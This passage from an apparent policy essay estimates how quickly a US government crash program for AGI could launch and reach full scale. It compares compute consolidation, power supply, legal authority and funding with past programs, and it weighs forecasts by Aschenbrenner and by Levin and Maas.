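The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than the 5.7 gigawatts New York City uses on average. Power plants larger than 3 gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build. Berg and Ho still expected chips to run short before power, because companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and a government could direct much of it to the project.

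Consolidation without extra spending would give the largest project four to five times as much compute as it would otherwise have. That is about a year's growth, since the compute used for the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year.

Berg and Ho assumed ample investment and political support from the start, so their estimate includes no delay before launch. They also warned that large training runs need trial runs first, and that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips. Such a war is also one of the shocks most likely to make a government launch a program, so it could bring both political support and a chip shortage.

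### When companies outspend the Manhattan Project

Money is less of an obstacle than it was in 1942. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, Fortune reported in October. That is about 2.4% of US GDP, using the GDP figure implied by Berg and Ho's estimates, compared with 0.4% for the Manhattan Project at its peak. Amazon alone plans to spend about $220 billion, close to the yearly budget that Berg and Ho imagined for the whole national project.

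The comparison somewhat overstates the companies' spending on AI in the United States, because they also spend on warehouses and offices, and some of the money goes abroad. But even if only half of it went to AI in the United States, that half would be three times the Manhattan Project's share of GDP. A government could not easily outspend companies on this scale, but it could add the authority to combine their work, set a single goal and put its own orders first.

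### Starting from December 2026

In July 2025, Berg and Ho's hypothetical project had 30 months until the end of 2027. If a shock instead came in early December 2026 and the government took the typical four months to fund a response, the project would start in April 2027. A 100-day training run would have to begin by late September to finish that year, leaving less than six months to get control of the chips, connect them and complete trial runs. None of the programs compared earlier reached full scale that quickly. The government might still finish by the end of 2027 if it paid one company to train a model on chips the company already runs, but this would give up most of the benefit of consolidation.

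No government has consolidated a country's AI compute, so there is no direct record of how long that takes. The closest cases are the COVID-19 vaccines and the mine-resistant vehicles, which existing companies made from designs that were ready or nearly ready. Scaling up production took 9 to 14 months. The table compares that with the median program, which took 20 to 31 months, and shows how many times METR's time horizon would double in each period.

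| What happens in December 2026 | Program funded | Route | Full scale | Doublings by full scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | April 2027 | Consolidate compute | January to June 2028 | 3.6 to 5 |
| Shock | April 2027 | Build new capacity | December 2028 to November 2029 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Warning only | December 2028 | Consolidate compute | September 2029 to February 2030 | 9.2 to 10.6 |
| Warning only | December 2028 | Build new capacity | August 2030 to July 2031 | 12 to 15 |

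A government would save 11 to 17 months by consolidating existing compute instead of building its own, and 20 months by responding as quickly as governments do after a shock rather than a warning. So a government that spent two years deciding to take over the companies' data centers would finish later than one that decided at once and built its own.

If the project started late, companies would keep adding chips in the meantime, and the government would take over all the chips that existed when the project began. The delay therefore would not waste compute, and the pooled project would probably still have several times as much as the largest single company. But if the merger stopped useful work for a year, the project would lose the year it gained from consolidation.

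### The runway

Pooling compute helps only if more compute leads to AGI. Levin and Maas call the period in which it would do so a "runway". By then, the main theoretical breakthroughs have been made, and a huge engineering project could speed up the remaining work. They use a problem's "surface area" to mean how easily people can divide it into parts and work on them at the same time. Extra money buys little progress on a problem with a small surface area, because each step depends on an insight from the one before.

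In 2020 they thought AGI research was most likely still approaching the runway. They also thought it possible that researchers had already reached the runway without knowing, or that there would never be one because a single cheap discovery would suddenly make AGI possible with existing hardware. In that last case a crash program would be useless, and a government might learn of the discovery only after a company had acted on it.

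Levin and Maas suggest several signs that a runway has appeared:

- Researchers have an agreed list of sub-problems that together would produce AGI.
- They can predict how much better a system gets with more data, compute or training time.
- Progress depends more on equipment than on rare talent.
- There are several ways around each likely obstacle, and tests give quick results.
- Companies or governments with inside knowledge suddenly start spending far more.

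The last of these has changed most. In 2020 no AI lab had multibillion-dollar annual funding, which Levin and Maas took as evidence that nobody knew how to turn that much money into AGI. By their reasoning, the spending of 2026 is evidence that companies now think they know how. The evidence is imperfect because companies also build data centers to serve paying customers. Tests give quick results in programming and mathematics but much slower ones in work that needs judgment, and there is no agreed list of what remains to be solved. The runway may therefore have begun for some kinds of work but not for others.

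Companies are also already spending heavily on AI, which Levin and Maas did not expect. They imagined a government effort 10 to 100 times as large as existing projects, but even ten times what the four companies plan to spend would be about a quarter of US GDP.

A government can also sprint too early. From 1983 to 1993, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year on a project that aimed at something like AGI, with only a primitive idea of what it would take. Levin and Maas fear that even an uncertain runway could set off a race, because each government would assume its rival could sprint too. A race would shorten the launch lag, but it would do so through fear of a rival, which also led the United States to build too many missiles after Sputnik.

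### What could still be slow

A president could not seize private data centers without authority from Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Truman had no power to seize private steel mills without such authority, even during the Korean War. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) mentions Title I of the Defense Production Act, which covers priority ratings, as a possible way to bring private AI projects into a national one. A rating could speed up government orders for computing, but it would not give the government a company's models or staff. Berg and Ho suggest that the government could also use the Act to requisition power plants, but Congress let the Act's requisition powers lapse in 1953.

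Companies might join willingly, which would be quicker than a court case. Barnett and Scher list inducements such as money, extra compute, less bureaucracy and help with security. Most of these would need an appropriation or a contract, and the companies' lawyers would have to agree on who owned the results. Patent terms delayed some of Vannevar Bush's contracts in 1940, when far less money was involved.

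Staff could be harder to move than chips. In *Situational Awareness*, chapter *IV. The Project*, former AI lab researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects a core team of a few hundred to work at a secure site, under constant monitoring and with less freedom to leave. They would all have to be vetted, and some would fail or refuse. A rule like the one Bush applied to the uranium committee could exclude the foreign-born researchers a project most needed.

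Merging rival labs would also be technically difficult. According to a figure Berg and Ho use, Google's own chips (TPUs) made up about a quarter of AI computing capacity in mid-2024, and software written for Nvidia's chips doesn't run on them without changes. Each company also has its own models, data and training methods. Someone would have to choose among them, and the teams whose work wasn't chosen might resign. Much of the computing capacity also serves customers, so using all of it for one training run would shut down services that businesses and government agencies use.

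New chip factories would take years to build, as they did under the CHIPS Act, and so would large power plants. A government that needed chips and electricity sooner would have to take them from other users and decide which users to take them from.

### What could be faster

AI could do some of the work of a crash program. Models that are good at programming could help adapt one company's software to another's chips, a task with a clear test of success. They could also draft contracts and plans. But people would still have to vote on appropriations and persuade researchers to move, and those steps may take longer.

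Preparation would probably save more time. Barnett and Scher recommend working out in advance how a project would bring companies together, because doing it later could be rushed and chaotic. Officials could draft a law, agree on contract terms with each company and get security clearances for key staff before anyone decided to launch. BARDA's existing staff and legal powers similarly saved time in 2020.

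A government could also act on a warning before any shock, as Britain did with radar. Since August 2026, US officials have had a voluntary procedure for testing new models before release, so they may learn of a dangerous ability before the public does. That helps only if someone with authority is willing to act on the result. The government has already had credible warnings. A congressional commission recommended an AGI program 24 months ago, which equals the median lag between a warning and the launch of a crash program.

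### Is the Manhattan Project the right comparison?

*Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (Martin and Halina, 2019) argues that the comparison fails in five ways. Physicists had done the hard science before 1942, while nobody in 2019 understood the principles of intelligence. The project had a clearly defined technical goal, and the Trinity test showed everyone that it had succeeded. The war and the arrival of refugees from Europe brought many of the world's experts together. The project also had unprecedented funding, and its staff feared that Hitler would get the bomb first.

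The point about funding is now out of date, since companies spend many times more each year than the Manhattan Project's total cost of about $30 billion in today's money. The point about science is weaker now, because companies can improve their models without fully understanding why they work. The lack of a clear goal is still a serious problem for a crash program. AGI has no equivalent of the Trinity test, so a director could not easily tell when to stop or which work to do first. Experts also still work for competing companies.

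Martin and Halina prefer to compare AI with the electrical grid, which private companies built piece by piece and governments later regulated. Every army needed electricity, but governments mostly bought it rather than developing it in a secret project. The same could happen with AI, which the US government already buys for its classified networks.

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, propose a national program modeled on Apollo rather than the Manhattan Project. They argue that a secret, military project would make the public distrust AI and could provoke a race with China, which is good at building power plants and data centers quickly. Their program would include education, health care, safety research, a national data infrastructure and new energy supplies. These may all be good ideas, but they don't share a single goal. Even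 Apollo, which had one clear goal and an existing agency, took three to four years to reach full scale, so a program this broad would be a poor response if AI advances quickly.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She does find the comparison useful for showing that both technologies give individuals enormous responsibility. A US president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. But unlike a nuclear weapon, which does its damage directly, a model does much of its harm later, when other people misuse it. A faster government laboratory would do little to reduce that danger. Gibbons wants the US government to have more time to deal with the threats, which is a reason to slow the companies down.

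### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness gave the best-known forecast of a state project in 2024. He predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, that the leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, and that Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. He expected the government to respond as it did to COVID in March 2020, when it seemed inactive and then shut down the country within weeks. He thought the trigger might be a frightening demonstration, such as a model that could hack critical systems on its own, or the discovery that China had infiltrated American labs. He considered the project inevitable and thought only its timing was uncertain.

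The deadline for Aschenbrenner's forecast has not passed, but something close to one of his triggers has already happened without the predicted result. Claude Mythos Preview alarmed officials in April 2026, and they responded with a mostly voluntary order and no new money. No major attack followed to make the danger plain to voters, so Aschenbrenner could fairly reply that the real shock is still to come.

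Crash programs typically launch four months after a shock, so a shock as late as August 2028 could still lead to a funded project by the end of that year. A project built from scratch would reach full scale by then only if the shock came almost immediately. A warning without a shock would typically produce funding only at the end of 2028.

The forecast is hard to score because Aschenbrenner allows for a wide range of outcomes. It doesn't require nationalization, and he suggests that labs might work with the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. Someone could stretch that description to cover existing government contracts. A fair test would be whether a single project had an official in charge, money on the scale of the task and control over the most advanced training. No known project met that test in early December 2026. His claim that one is inevitable is also too strong, since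 the government could keep buying AI, regulate it or stop its development.

### Building, securing and restraining AI

Whether a delay is too long may depend on the government's aim. If the aim is to build AGI before anyone else, a government that relies on consolidation would need about a year after a shock, and perhaps much less if it backed the leading company. It would be too late if that company or a rival country had already built AGI.

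Securing AI means preventing others from stealing a model's weights (the numbers produced by training) or the methods used to develop it. Some steps, such as limiting who has access, could take weeks. Protection against a determined foreign government would need vetted staff and secure data centers, and Aschenbrenner wants a couple of years for it. Delay is especially harmful here because a government cannot get a stolen copy back. A state project that began with poor security could also make theft more rewarding, since it would put the best work of several companies in one place.

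Restraint is the response that can begin fastest, as it did with the export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026. But a halt is much harder to maintain than to order. Barnett and Scher, who work at a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of dangerous AI, think a short pause could start in the United States because most advanced development happens there. A long pause would need other countries to agree, and inspectors would have to find and monitor large collections of chips. Better training methods would also gradually let people do more with the chips they already had.

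Barnett and Scher oppose a national race to AGI because it would leave too little time to notice that a system was unsafe. Supporters of a national project reply that private companies are racing anyway, and that a government could slow down more easily if it controlled all the leading labs. That control would help only if the government wanted to slow down, and the Manhattan Project continued after Germany had surrendered and could no longer build a bomb.

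Better security for model weights, a reliable count of advanced chips and a way to monitor the largest training runs would help with all three aims. These measures would be useful whether a government later chose to build AGI or to stop it, so it could start on them now, before deciding, just as Eisenhower could put bombers on alert before he knew how many missiles the Soviets had.
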